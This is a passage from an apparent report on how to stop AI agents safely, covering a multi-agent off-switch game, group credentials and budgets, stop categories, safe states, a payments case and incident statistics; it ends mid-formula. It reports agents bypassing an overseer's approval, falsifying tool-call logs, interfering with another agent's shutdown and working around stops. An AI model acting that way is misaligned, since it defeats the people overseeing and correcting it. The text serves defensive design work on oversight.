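Agents can also undermine a stop without learning anything, because of what each expects the others to do. In the off-switch game described earlier, a robot that is unsure what a person wants gains by waiting for approval. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines whether this still holds when two such agents share one overseer.

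In the main example, each agent controls one advertising campaign. It can launch the campaign without the manager's approval, wait for the manager to decide, or scrap it. Let u₁ and u₂ be what the campaigns would earn if each ran alone. If both run, they split the budget 40/60 and the firm earns 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true values but makes mistakes, approving a campaign worth 1 only 73% of the time when the alternative is earning nothing. The manager makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value.

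The table shows what each agent expects the firm to earn, with the first agent's estimate before the second's.

| | Second launches | Second waits | Second scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is scrapped, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), so an agent on its own defers. If both are waiting, the first agent can raise its estimate from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching, because the manager can then no longer run only the campaign the first agent distrusts. The second agent then does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03). Both launching is the only pair of definite choices in the table where neither agent gains by changing its choice alone. Both agents end up with lower expectations than if both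 had waited.

The cause is that each agent's decision now affects only part of the result. For beliefs that follow a bell curve, an agent waits only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where μ is the gain it expects from acting, σ is its uncertainty about that gain, and β measures how error-prone the manager is (here 1). On its own, the first agent has a μ of 0.48 and a limit of 0.5, so it waits. If the second campaign is certain to run, the first agent's choice adds only

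0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂

The expected gain falls to 0.384, but the limit falls much further, to 0.16, so the agent launches.

The example is rather fragile because both agents were barely within the limit to begin with. Agrawal and colleagues report finding the same failure with several other ways of combining the two results. They also prove that any number of agents remain deferential together if each is deferential alone and their effects add up. A firm could get closer to additive effects by giving each campaign its own fixed budget, as long as the campaigns don't compete for the same customers.

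The model assumes that the agents choose at the same moment and can't communicate, unlike those in the July incident. It also assumes that an agent can bypass the manager. A gate that launches nothing without approval would prevent this, whatever the agents expect of one another.

### Stopping the group as a unit

To stop a group of agents together instead of finding them one at a time, an operator first needs a register of every delegated process. An agent or script can't start until the software that launches it has recorded there its identity, the job it belongs to, who or what requested it, the machine it runs on and when it must end.

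To stop the expense job, the operator first blocks new entries for it, then ends every process listed under it. The order matters because agents can multiply faster than an operator can stop them. If each of 1,200 agents starts a helper every two minutes, the group gains 600 members in the first minute, while the operator might stop only 50. Once new starts are blocked, the operator can finish in 24 minutes at that rate, and a script working through the register would take far less time. Perez compares stopping networked systems to halting a train, which affects the rest of the line and so needs coordination across the network.

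The agents must not be able to edit the register of where each model is running. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though the known cases were small tests. With a complete register, OpenAI could have found the last version saved before 29 July.

But it would not have shown who was working for whom, because the agents in July delegated by messaging agents that OpenAI had already launched as separate tests. An operator facing such a group also has to stop agents based on what they have accessed, for instance every agent that has used a compromised store. This will stop some agents that did nothing wrong, since a few read the board, objected to what was happening and left.

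With a group credential, an operator can lock out every agent in the group at once. Each agent also has its own credential, so the operator can tell from the logs which agent did what, but services accept it only while the group credential is valid. Revoking the group credential blocks every agent in the group at services that check it on every use. Agents can still use passwords they have found elsewhere, and an agent that has obtained the key that signs credentials can make new ones until the operator replaces that key.

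A shared budget that expires can stop a group of agents that nobody is watching. Limits on individual agents don't do this, because 1,200 agents limited to 1,000 tool calls each can still make 1.2 million calls. Every sub-agent draws on the shared budget of the job that started it. If that budget is 10,000 calls an hour, 1,200 agents making 20 calls a minute each use it up in 25 seconds. Unused calls lapse at the end of the hour, and a person has to approve any increase.

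The July incident offers some support for this. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days, and the attack weakened as their runs ended. But OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, each with its own budget, and many of them joined the attack. With a single budget for the whole test, the new agents would have drawn on the same total. However, one faulty agent can use up a shared budget and halt the others, so a deployer should reserve part of it for tasks that must not stop halfway.

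<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: no page was supplied for the Knecht study or the Berkeley and Santa Cruz work. Both are therefore left out, although the brief asks for them. -->

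## Reaching a safe state and dealing with what has already been done

Some tasks must not stop halfway, because whatever the system was acting on carries on after the system halts. A safe state is one in which people can leave the halted system and everything it was acting on alone without further harm.

A railway accident shows the difference. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about seven miles above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. As Perez recounts, hand brakes and air brakes together held the train. That night the lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed. With no locomotive running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train began to roll just before 1 a.m. and derailed in the centre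 of town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The train was stationary and the engine was off, so both halts had worked. But shutting off the engine removed what was keeping the stationary train safe. Canadian and US regulators responded with rules on securing stopped trains.

### Three stop categories

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. *Stop Categories*, a page in a Universal Robots manual, summarises them. The standard doesn't cover software agents, so the last column of the table is an analogy.

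| Category | What the machine does | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once and stops without control | Someone kills the program or cuts the power to its server |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | The program completes or cancels its current action and saves its record, then shuts down and loses its credentials |
| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | The agent waits between steps, with its program running and its credentials valid |

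In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. Killing an agent's program is like a category 0 stop because it may leave work unfinished, with only three of five linked records changed, for example.

The company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when a safety-related part of its control system fails. A controlled stop needs a working controller, so it is a poor choice when the controller is faulty. For an agent, fixed code in the program should handle the winding down, because asking the model to do it would give a suspect component more time to act. If the operator isn't sure about the program either, a timer on another machine can kill it after, say, 30 seconds, whether or not it has finished.

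wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's glossary entry, allows categories 0 and 1 for shutdown in danger but not category 2. The same rule would suit agents. A pause with valid credentials is fine while an agent waits for approval, but not when someone suspects it of doing damage.

Schneider Electric explains that a risk assessment determines which categories a machine's builder has to provide. It also warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while the machine coasts to a halt, and lists death among the possible results of ignoring this. Similarly, scripts started by an AI agent can still be running after the agent is stopped. If staff begin correcting records during that time, a script may overwrite their corrections.

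### When the obvious stop is the wrong one

An abrupt halt is dangerous in a chemical plant because the process contains heat, pressure and reactive material that can escape. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. Perez describes several layers of protection that back up the operators, starting with automatic shutdown by sensors and valves, followed by relief valves and physical containment. Plants are commonly designed so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state.

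An operator can safely cut off an AI system that adjusts a reactor's cooling, as long as a conventional controller takes over. Cutting power to the cooling pump as well could cause an accident.

A safe default can also catch faults that nobody has noticed. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it accidentally put the controllers into their failed-safe state, which shut the plant down.

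A standing two-legged robot has no such default, because its motors constantly correct its balance. If someone cuts the power, it falls. For a 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 60 × 9.8 × 0.7 = 410 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from about 4 metres. A category 1 stop would let the robot kneel before it loses power. A category 2 stop would leave the power on and keep the robot standing, but only as long as its balancing software works. If that software is faulty, letting the robot fall may be less harmful than leaving the power on, and people need to keep their distance.

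Designers choose a system's safe state in advance, and their choice can be wrong for the situation. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian while carrying out a programmed pull-over, and California then suspended the company's permits for driverless cars. Staying still would have been safer because the pedestrian was caught by the car. A car therefore needs to check whether it is in contact with a person before it moves again, and to stay where it is if its sensors can't rule that out. This rule would need an exception for a car on a level crossing, where a train could hit it.

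The effect of a passenger alarm on a British train depends on where the train is. If someone uses the alarm at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, the train keeps going while the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

Passengers who use a train's alarm may not know that anyone has received it. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers saw little or no response to their alarm. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. An agent that needs time to wind down should confirm the stop order at once and show how long stopping will take. Otherwise the user may reasonably assume that the stop has failed and force the agent off in the middle of a payment.

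### Forty invoices

Suppose a payments agent has 40 approved invoices of €1,000 each. The bank has paid 25 and holds 10 in a queue for release at 5 p.m. The agent has not yet sent the remaining 5. At 3 p.m. staff discover that someone has tampered with the suppliers' account numbers and want to stop everything.

The result depends on where they apply the stop. The table is for a bank that checks the agent's credential when it accepts an instruction but not again when it releases the money.

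| Stop applied to | 25 paid | 10 in the bank's queue | 5 not yet sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stay paid | Go out at 5 p.m. | Stay unsent, unless the program already has instructions to send them |
| Program | Stay paid | Go out at 5 p.m. | Stay unsent, unless other software restarts the program |
| Bank credential | Stay paid | Go out at 5 p.m. | The bank rejects them |
| Bank's queue | Stay paid | Remain at the bank | The program can send them, but the bank holds them too |
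| Power to the program's server | Stay paid | Go out at 5 p.m. | Stay unsent until the server restarts |

Only holding the queue saves the €10,000 still in it, and no stop recovers the €25,000 already sent. A Gulf News opinion piece about a similar hypothetical case advises businesses to check whether each payment is pending, complete or can still be stopped.

Staff should hold the queue first, then end the program and revoke its credential. If the bank requires that credential for cancellations, staff who revoke it first can no longer cancel the ten queued payments themselves. A separate staff credential that can cancel payments but not make them would avoid this problem.

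Holding the queue isn't always right, however. If staff had stopped the agent because it was sending rude emails, the ten payments would be legitimate, and holding them would only make suppliers wait. Someone who understands the fault has to decide what happens to the payments.

Besides any loss of logs, a power cut can leave the agent's record out of date. If the power fails after the program has sent invoice 36 but before it has recorded doing so, the agent's record lists that invoice among five unsent ones, although it is already among the eleven in the bank's queue. As with the hotel bill in the first section, the agent could then submit the same invoice twice, so staff have to reconcile its record with the bank's list before restarting it.

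### Designing actions for a stop

The usual way to avoid losing work is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the task's state from which the program can continue. But a checkpoint records only the agent's state. If the program saves one after every ten invoices, the latest was saved after invoice 30. Restarting from there sends payments for invoices 31 to 40, although the bank already has 31 to 35 in its queue. If the bank then releases everything, it pays €5,000 twice. Saving more often reduces the risk of duplicate payments but can't eliminate it, because the program can always fail between sending a payment and recording it.

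Designers can make an action safe to repeat after a restart. Setting a customer's credit limit to €500 twice has the same effect as setting it once, but raising it by €500 twice doesn't. A payment is safe to repeat if it carries a unique reference and the bank refuses to process the same reference again. The program should derive the reference from the invoice number. If it generated a random one for each attempt, the bank would treat the repeat as a new payment. The model shouldn't choose the reference either, because after a restart it might give the same payment a different one.

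For the payments that should never have gone out, a delay is more useful. Perez proposes that the law require an interval between an instruction and its irreversible effect for certain actions. A bank could hold a transfer before settlement, a deleted file could stay recoverable, and a message could wait before release. If an agent makes r payments a minute, staff take T minutes to stop it, and each payment waits D minutes, the number beyond recall is

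r × (T − D)

or zero if D is longer than T. At one payment a minute and 45 minutes to react, staff lose control of 45 payments without a delay and 15 with a half-hour delay. With an hour's delay they can still cancel all of them. The price is that every legitimate payment also arrives an hour late. Perez would therefore limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

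Staff can deal with an action that has already taken effect in two ways. The first is rollback, which restores an earlier copy of the data. It works for systems the deployer controls, but it can also erase other people's work. Restoring the supplier database to its state at 9 a.m. would remove the tampered account numbers along with every correct change employees had made since. The second is to reverse only the agent's changes, which staff can do if the agent has its own identity in the log. They still have to check whether any later work depends on those changes.

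A payment that has reached someone else's account needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the old one, such as asking for a refund. This may fail. If each of the 25 recipients independently had a 90% chance of returning the money, the chance of recovering everything would be 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, and on average €2,500 would be permanently lost. Compensation also has to happen in the right order. If the agent created a supplier, entered its bank details and paid it, staff should recover the payment before deleting the supplier, because they need those details to trace the money. The stopped agent shouldn't carry out the repairs itself, because whatever caused the original mistake could also affect the repairs.

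All of this depends on knowing what the agent did. The program can write one log entry just before it sends a payment and another when the bank confirms it. After a crash, staff need to check any payment that has the first entry but not the second. The agent must not be able to change this log. Perez also recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them. The law rarely requires any records to be preserved when a system stops. The one partial exception among the rules in force that Perez surveyed is a Chinese rule that requires providers of human-like AI services to store the relevant records if they stop a service because of a major security threat.

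### Who may restart the system, and from what state

None of the AI laws and standards in that survey specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Aviation has a more developed procedure. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, but let aircraft already in the air complete their next planned landing.

The grounding had no set end date. The regulator lifted it on 18 November 2020, after specifying the corrections that each aircraft needed before flying again, including a software change. Pilots also needed new training. The regulator required proof that the risk was gone before the aircraft could return, but it didn't require the accident investigations to be finished.

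A company can apply the same principle on a smaller scale. Restarting the payments agent should need approval from both someone who can confirm the fault is fixed and someone responsible for the money. Gulf News advises agreeing on these roles before an incident, because technical staff may know how to disconnect a system but not what the interruption affects.

They also have to choose what state the agent restarts from. Continuing from the moment of the stop is quickest, but the agent's record still contains the tampered account numbers. A checkpoint from before the tampering avoids this if somebody can establish when the tampering happened. The safest option is a fresh start, with an empty record and a list of unpaid invoices that staff have checked against the bank. This loses anything useful the agent had worked out, such as which supplier has two names. Machine builders accept a similar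 loss. The US standard NFPA 79 uses the same three stop categories, and Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* notes that a category 0 stop requires a reset to the initial state.

### Handing back control in flight

When a person takes over a moving vehicle for two seconds and then returns control, the AI system has to continue from wherever the person left the vehicle, with a memory of events it didn't choose. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a learned drone pilot copes with this.

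In their simulation, a drone crosses an area 20 metres by 20 metres while avoiding ten moving aircraft. It can track at most three of them at a time, and the data is delayed and sometimes missing. Each time step lasts a tenth of a second, and the drone sees its destination in only 5 of every 45 steps. It therefore needs a memory, so the network that steers it carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. A version without memory reached its destination only about 10% of the time, even with just three other aircraft.

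For each test, Conrad and colleagues ran the same flight twice, once uninterrupted and once with a supervisor steering for one or two seconds. The supervisors ranged from a planner with perfect information to an antagonist that steered towards other aircraft. The researchers excluded pairs in which either flight crashed during the interruption or within 15 steps of handback, so that they wouldn't blame the drone for a hopeless position. They counted lost successes, the pairs in which the interrupted flight failed and the uninterrupted one succeeded.

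Even interruptions meant to help caused some failures, and longer ones caused more. Four interruptions of 5 steps each led to lost successes in about 30% of pairs, compared with 48% for one interruption of 20 steps. Three interruptions of 10 steps each led to about 35%, even though the supervisor was in control for 30 steps in total rather than 20. The drone's memory apparently recovered during the short spells of normal flight between interruptions.

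To separate the effect of memory from that of position, the team took the drone's memory (its hidden state) from an interrupted flight and inserted it into the matching undisturbed flight at the moment of handback. Collisions rose by 4.6%, even though the drone was in the right place. Position matters too, because an altered memory changes the drone's steering, which changes what it sees next and alters its memory further.

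Wiping the memory at handback made collisions more frequent, because it also erased what the drone knew about the traffic. Hiding or freezing its observations during the interruption didn't reliably help either. What did help was telling the network about the override. Conrad and colleagues added two inputs, the action that the network had last proposed and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. They tried three designs:

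- The network processes these inputs separately and then combines them with its other observations in one memory.
- It keeps a separate memory for them.
- It uses them to adjust how strongly each observation affects its memory.

In the main comparison, collisions after handback fell from 15% of pairs with the ordinary network to 4–6%, and lost successes fell from 23% to 7–14%. Performance without interruptions didn't get worse. The ordinary network was also trained with interruptions, so that training alone doesn't explain the difference.

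The separate memory helped least. When a supervisor always stepped in as another aircraft came within 2 metres, about 47% of flights using it were lost successes, hardly better than with the ordinary network. In a trial with one human operator and 40 interrupted flights per design, lost successes fell from about 65% to between 21% and 25% with the new designs. These results come from a simplified two-dimensional simulation, and one operator is too few to show how people in general would affect the drone.

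The same principle probably applies to office agents, although this experiment didn't test any. If an employee takes over the payments task and cancels three invoices, the agent's record still lists them as queued. Before handing back control, the program should add an entry stating who changed what. It should also check that the agent's next step reflects the change, since language models in the tests by Wu and colleagues often treated corrections that arrived midway as unreliable.

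### "A safe state" in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider, which here means the company that puts the system on the market, must build in this capability and describe the oversight measures in the technical documentation and the instructions for use. The deployer assigns the people who oversee the system.

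This duty doesn't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how a system should reach one. It also doesn't specify who may order a halt and on what evidence, or what the operator must preserve. No public authority has the power to use the stop button.

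The lack of a definition of "safe state" matters most for effects outside the system. The payments agent illustrates the problem, though it probably wouldn't count as high-risk. On a narrow reading, the agent is in a safe state once its program has stopped cleanly, even though €10,000 will still go to the wrong accounts at 5 p.m. On a broad reading, it isn't in a safe state until someone has dealt with the queued payments, which the bank controls and the provider doesn't. The narrow reading is easier to test but leaves out much of the harm, while the broad reading would require the provider to guarantee something it may be unable to deliver alone.

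A workable rule could borrow from the machinery standard and require the provider to name, for each task, the safe state, the time needed to reach it and the outside services that have to keep working until then. An inspector could then test the stop against that description, and a deployer would know what to arrange with its bank before switching the agent on.

For essential services, the description would have to include the people who depend on the system. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. The plants stay down after the agent is stopped and take days to recover. Perez therefore proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI-related interruption, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Neither the AI Act nor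 the business continuity rules he examined impose this duty.

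## How reliable the interruption points are, alone and together

A stop at any of the places described so far succeeds only if five things happen in order. Somebody notices the danger (N), somebody with the authority to act decides to stop the system (D), the order arrives (A), it takes effect (E), and the activity has no other route left (R). An automatic monitor can take over the first two. The chance of success is

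P(stop) = P(N) × P(D | N) × P(A | N, D) × P(E | N, D, A) × P(R | N, D, A, E)

where the bar means "given that". Each factor covers only the cases in which everything before it went well, so the formula holds even if the steps influence one another.

Suppose, using invented figures, that staff notice a faulty agent in time in 60% of cases and then decide to stop it in 80% of those. The order reaches the right place 95% of the time, the stop mechanism works 99% of the time, and the agent has no other route 90% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 41% chance of stopping the agent. A perfect mechanism would add less than half a percentage point, while raising the chance of noticing to 80% would bring the result to 54%. The overall chance can never exceed that of the least reliable step, so improving an already good mechanism achieves little while people notice too late. To reach 99% overall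 with five equally reliable steps, each would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

### What a delay costs

An agent that acts every 2 seconds completes 45 actions while a person takes 90 seconds to respond. If the interruption mechanism then takes 4 seconds to work, the agent completes 2 more. Halving the person's response time would prevent about 22 actions, compared with one for halving the mechanism's.

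Some faults give a warning, but usually a short one. Perez argues that the common failure in realistic settings is drift, in which an agent takes one sensible-looking step after another until it does something it shouldn't. He cites a monitor built by Dhodapkar and Pishori that detected 94.7% of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At one step every 2 seconds, that is about 7 seconds of warning, which is too short for a person who needs 90 seconds to respond.

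An automatic hold can stop the agent in time. The monitor pauses the agent at once, so the owner waits during the 90 seconds a person needs to respond, and the agent doesn't take 45 more actions. But false alarms also pause the agent, and they add up quickly over a long task. The deployer could also slow the agent to at most one step every 24 seconds, so that 3.7 steps of warning give a person about 90 seconds to respond. That would make most agents useless, but it may be acceptable for the few irreversible actions.

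### People with a stop within reach

By Perez's account, two of the riders who passed the trapped man on the Massachusetts escalator in February 2026 pulled at him briefly before moving on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Those two had noticed that something was wrong, but nobody pressed the button. Perez also cites research on public conflicts in which at least one bystander intervened in nine cases out of ten, so a general unwillingness to help probably doesn't fully explain why nobody pressed it.

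After the death, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the stop button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody pressed it within about two minutes. One case doesn't prove that the campaign worked, since the death had also been in the news, but reminders are cheap. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator buttons inconspicuous for fear of pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

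Training and a clear rule may not be enough either. An aircraft's approach to a runway is unstable if, for instance, the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing. Pilots are then supposed to go around, which means abandoning the landing and trying again. They have the controls in their hands, but according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. If P(D | N) were 3%, even a flawless mechanism would succeed at most 3% of the time.

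That figure is not an estimate for AI agents, but the likely reason behind it applies to them too. Most pilots who continue an unstable approach presumably land safely, and each safe landing makes the rule look overcautious. A supervisor who has watched fifty alarms about an agent come to nothing will also start to see the alarms as overcautious. Attention also fades when a person watches a process that rarely needs them. Aviation responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. A deployer can go further and have the alarm pause the agent until a person resumes it, so that the agent stays halted if the supervisor isn't paying attention.

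Deciding whether to interrupt an agent is even harder when nobody knows whose agent is causing the harm. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, attribution emerged as a key need. Companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. In Cybernews's *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga says the difficulty is "knowing which one to stop, in time".

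### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez tried to measure how often anything stops a harmful AI system in practice. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He set 80 aside to develop his categories. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then coded the other 1,400 separately, neither seeing the other's answers. For each incident they read the same summary and up to eight reports, and answered three questions:

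1. Was an AI system central to the harm?
2. What, if anything, stopped the system?
3. Was a stop feasible, and if none existed, was the missing element technical or legal?

Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in roughly 80% of these, but on feasibility in only 60%. He judged some disagreements himself and settled the rest with rules fixed in advance. Where no rule decided a case, he chose the answer less favourable to his own argument.

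Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents (80%). Resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share to about 86%. Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm, not if the system was withdrawn after the harm was complete. For example, a security robot in a Californian shopping centre hit a small child in 2016 and resumed its patrol. The centre took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as having no stop.

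Institutions stopped the system in most of the other 241 incidents. Private organisations, usually the developer or operator, withdrew it in 76 cases. Government agencies ordered a halt in 58 cases and courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system worked in real time in 32 cases, or 13% of all stops.

In 340 of the 972 failures, somebody had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had created it. (Financial Express reported that the whole 80% had no usable stop, which overlooks the 340.) Counting the 241 successes, people used an available stop in about 41% of the incidents that had one. This is a rough estimate for the early links of the chain, and probably too low for AI systems in general. A stop that prevents harm rarely gets into a database of harms, and Perez's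 rule for doubtful cases counted many of them as unused stops.

The table shows what was missing in the 632 incidents without a stop. "Legal" means a stop was technically possible, but nobody had the authority to carry it out or compel it.

| Incidents | Legal element missing | Technical element missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
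| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

The overall legal share of 80% depends heavily on one convention. Perez's coding rules treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the ground that a duty to remove them is missing. Claude cites that convention in its stated reasons for 331 of the 506 legal cases. Perez calculates that recoding the 78 cases settled by one related rule would lower the legal share to 68%. A reader who rejected the convention altogether could well reach the opposite overall result.

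The finding for agentic systems doesn't depend on deepfakes, but it rests on few cases. Of the 30 technical gaps there, 15 involve vehicles, 8 involve robots, only 6 involve software agents, and 1 involves another kind of system. The physical harms category also includes many chatbot cases, which account for 18 of its 51 technical gaps and mostly concern self-harm or medical advice. The table is therefore a reason to build stops into cars and robots, but it provides little evidence about office agents.

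Two models that agree can both be wrong. Perez re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in 5. The classification by autonomy was among the least reliable, which weakens his finding that stops become more common as autonomy rises (18% for non-agentic systems, 32% for agentic ones). Only two incidents involved a system that resisted a stop, but the data end in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

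Even perfect coding wouldn't show which interruption point works best, because the database collects harms, not attempts to stop a system. Comparing the points would require a record of every attempt, including where someone tried to stop the system and whether it worked.

### Two stops that fail together

If one stop may fail, the obvious remedy is a second. Two stops that each fail 1 time in 100 fail together 1 time in 10,000, provided their failures are independent. They rarely are. Engineers often allow for common-cause failure with a simple model in which a fraction β of each stop's failures comes from a cause that disables both. If each stop fails with probability p, both fail with probability

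βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1% and β at 10%, this is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. The shared cause produces only a tenth of the failures but accounts for 0.001 of that total, which is almost all of the risk. The next table extends the calculation to three stops, assuming that the shared cause disables all of them.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two stops both fail | Three stops all fail |
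|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,904 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,694 | 1 in 1,997 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

When a tenth of failures share a cause, a third stop barely helps. Halving the shared part from 10% to 5% helps far more, and it may cost no more than a second administrator account. Likely shared causes for an agent's stops include these:

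- **One administrator account.** If the same login controls the gateway, the credentials and the server, a lockout disables all three stops. So does an agent that obtains the login.
- **One network.** Orders to the gateway and to the server may travel over the same connection. A stop that acts when it loses contact, such as an expiring credential, still works when that connection fails.
- **One monitoring model.** If a single model triggers every stop, anything it misses gets past all of them. A monitor based on the same model as the agent may also make the same mistakes.
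- **One security product.** CrowdStrike's kill switch, as Cybernews describes it, ends an agent, blocks its relaunch and cuts its network access. These cover three different routes, but a fault in the product could disable all of them.
- **One person or one diagnosis.** The only employee who knows the procedure may be asleep. Or everyone may act on the same wrong theory, as Knight Capital's staff did when they removed the new code.

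The agents' behaviour in July was one reason not to let one agent shut down another. Financial Express reports a second reason, from an experiment by Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff with 17 models. Agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Explicitly telling agents not to interfere reduced the interference but didn't end it. The setting was artificial, so the rate doesn't predict what a commercial monitor would do.

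The independence assumption would be less accurate for a capable agent that works against its stops. Unlike a random fault, such an agent might look for the next stop after getting past the first, and the skill that defeats one stop may well defeat a similar one. The stops then need to differ in kind, like a gateway and a bank's own freeze, which run on different firms' computers under different administrators.

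Extra stops also halt more good work. If either of two stops can halt an agent and each does so wrongly on 1 day in 100, the agent loses about 2 days in 100. A common solution in industry is to install three sensors and act when at least two detect danger. If each sensor independently misses 1% of real dangers, the group misses 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³, or about 1 in 3,400. The same formula applies to false alarms. Using three copies of one model this way would add almost no reliability, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

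Adding more stops that wait for an order from staff doesn't help when staff don't notice the danger. In the earlier example, staff noticed and decided in time in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of cases, so such stops can't succeed more often than that. Stops that work by default don't have this limit. Suppose the deployer adds a shared budget that expires, and that this alone would end half of all faulty runs in time. If its successes are independent of the staff's, the combined chance of a timely stop rises from 41% to 1 − 0.59 × 0.5, or about 70%.

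### Comparing the places

The next table rates seven places. Ratings marked "measured" are based on a test, and those marked "incident" are based on a documented case. The other ratings are based on reasoning about how the parts work. The last column records who normally has control and isn't a rating.

| Place | Independence | Speed | Precision | Coverage | Who holds the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
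| Inputs | Low for a stop message (measured), higher for a blocked channel | From the model's next input | One agent | Incomplete if timers or tool results still reach the model | User or deployer |
| Inside the model | Low for trained obedience, medium for a probe | Before the action exists | One answer, with some false alarms (measured) | Only copies that the provider runs | Provider |
| Actions | High if the gate runs elsewhere | Microseconds for a simple decision (measured), longer with other checks | One call, tool or account | Only routes that pass the gate (incident) | Deployer or owner of the service |
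| Program | Medium, because the agent may reach its own machine's controls | Seconds | One agent | One copy, without the jobs it has handed on | Whoever runs the program |
| Server | High if the agent can't reach the control console | Seconds to minutes | Everything on the server | One server, while copies elsewhere continue (incident) | Deployer, provider or cloud operator |
| Chip | High in design | Up to the length of a licence | Everything on the chip | Only chips with the mechanism | Nobody yet; a manufacturer or regulator in the proposals |
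| Power | Very high | At once behind the backup supply, otherwise hours or days | Everything on the site | One site | Data centre or utility |

Only three of the 28 ratings rest on tests, and two more rest on incidents. The tests are narrow. KILLBENCH measured obedience to text on web pages, the false-alarm figures come mostly from chats, and the microsecond timings come from a trial of one component. In the Knight Capital incident, most checks were upstream of the faulty router. In the OpenAI incident, staff found another version of the model still running days after they thought they had stopped every version.

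Independence generally increases from the top of the table to the bottom, while precision decreases, so it makes sense to combine an interruption point near the top with one further down. A gate on actions and a separately administered server shutdown are a good pair for most office agents. The gate is quick and precise, and the shutdown still works if the agent gets around the gate. Chips and power are a last resort when whoever runs the system won't cooperate.

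### Whether to start narrow or broad

The main argument for trying a narrow stop first is that it does less damage when the alarm is false. People are therefore likely to use it sooner, which matters because the decision to stop is one of the least reliable steps. The Indian Express (2026) notes that power grids and financial systems are so interconnected that shutting down AI systems abruptly could disrupt daily life and even allow cyberattacks. Knecht and colleagues also found more interference when a shutdown was harder to reverse, which favours a pause over a deletion.

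The case for starting with a broad stop is that a narrow one requires someone to know what is wrong. The harm grows while they find out, as it did at Knight Capital.

A simple calculation shows when each is better. Let the narrow stop cost c in lost work and succeed with probability s. If it fails, staff need T minutes to find out, the harm continues at h per minute, and they then use the broad stop, which costs C. Starting narrow is cheaper on average if

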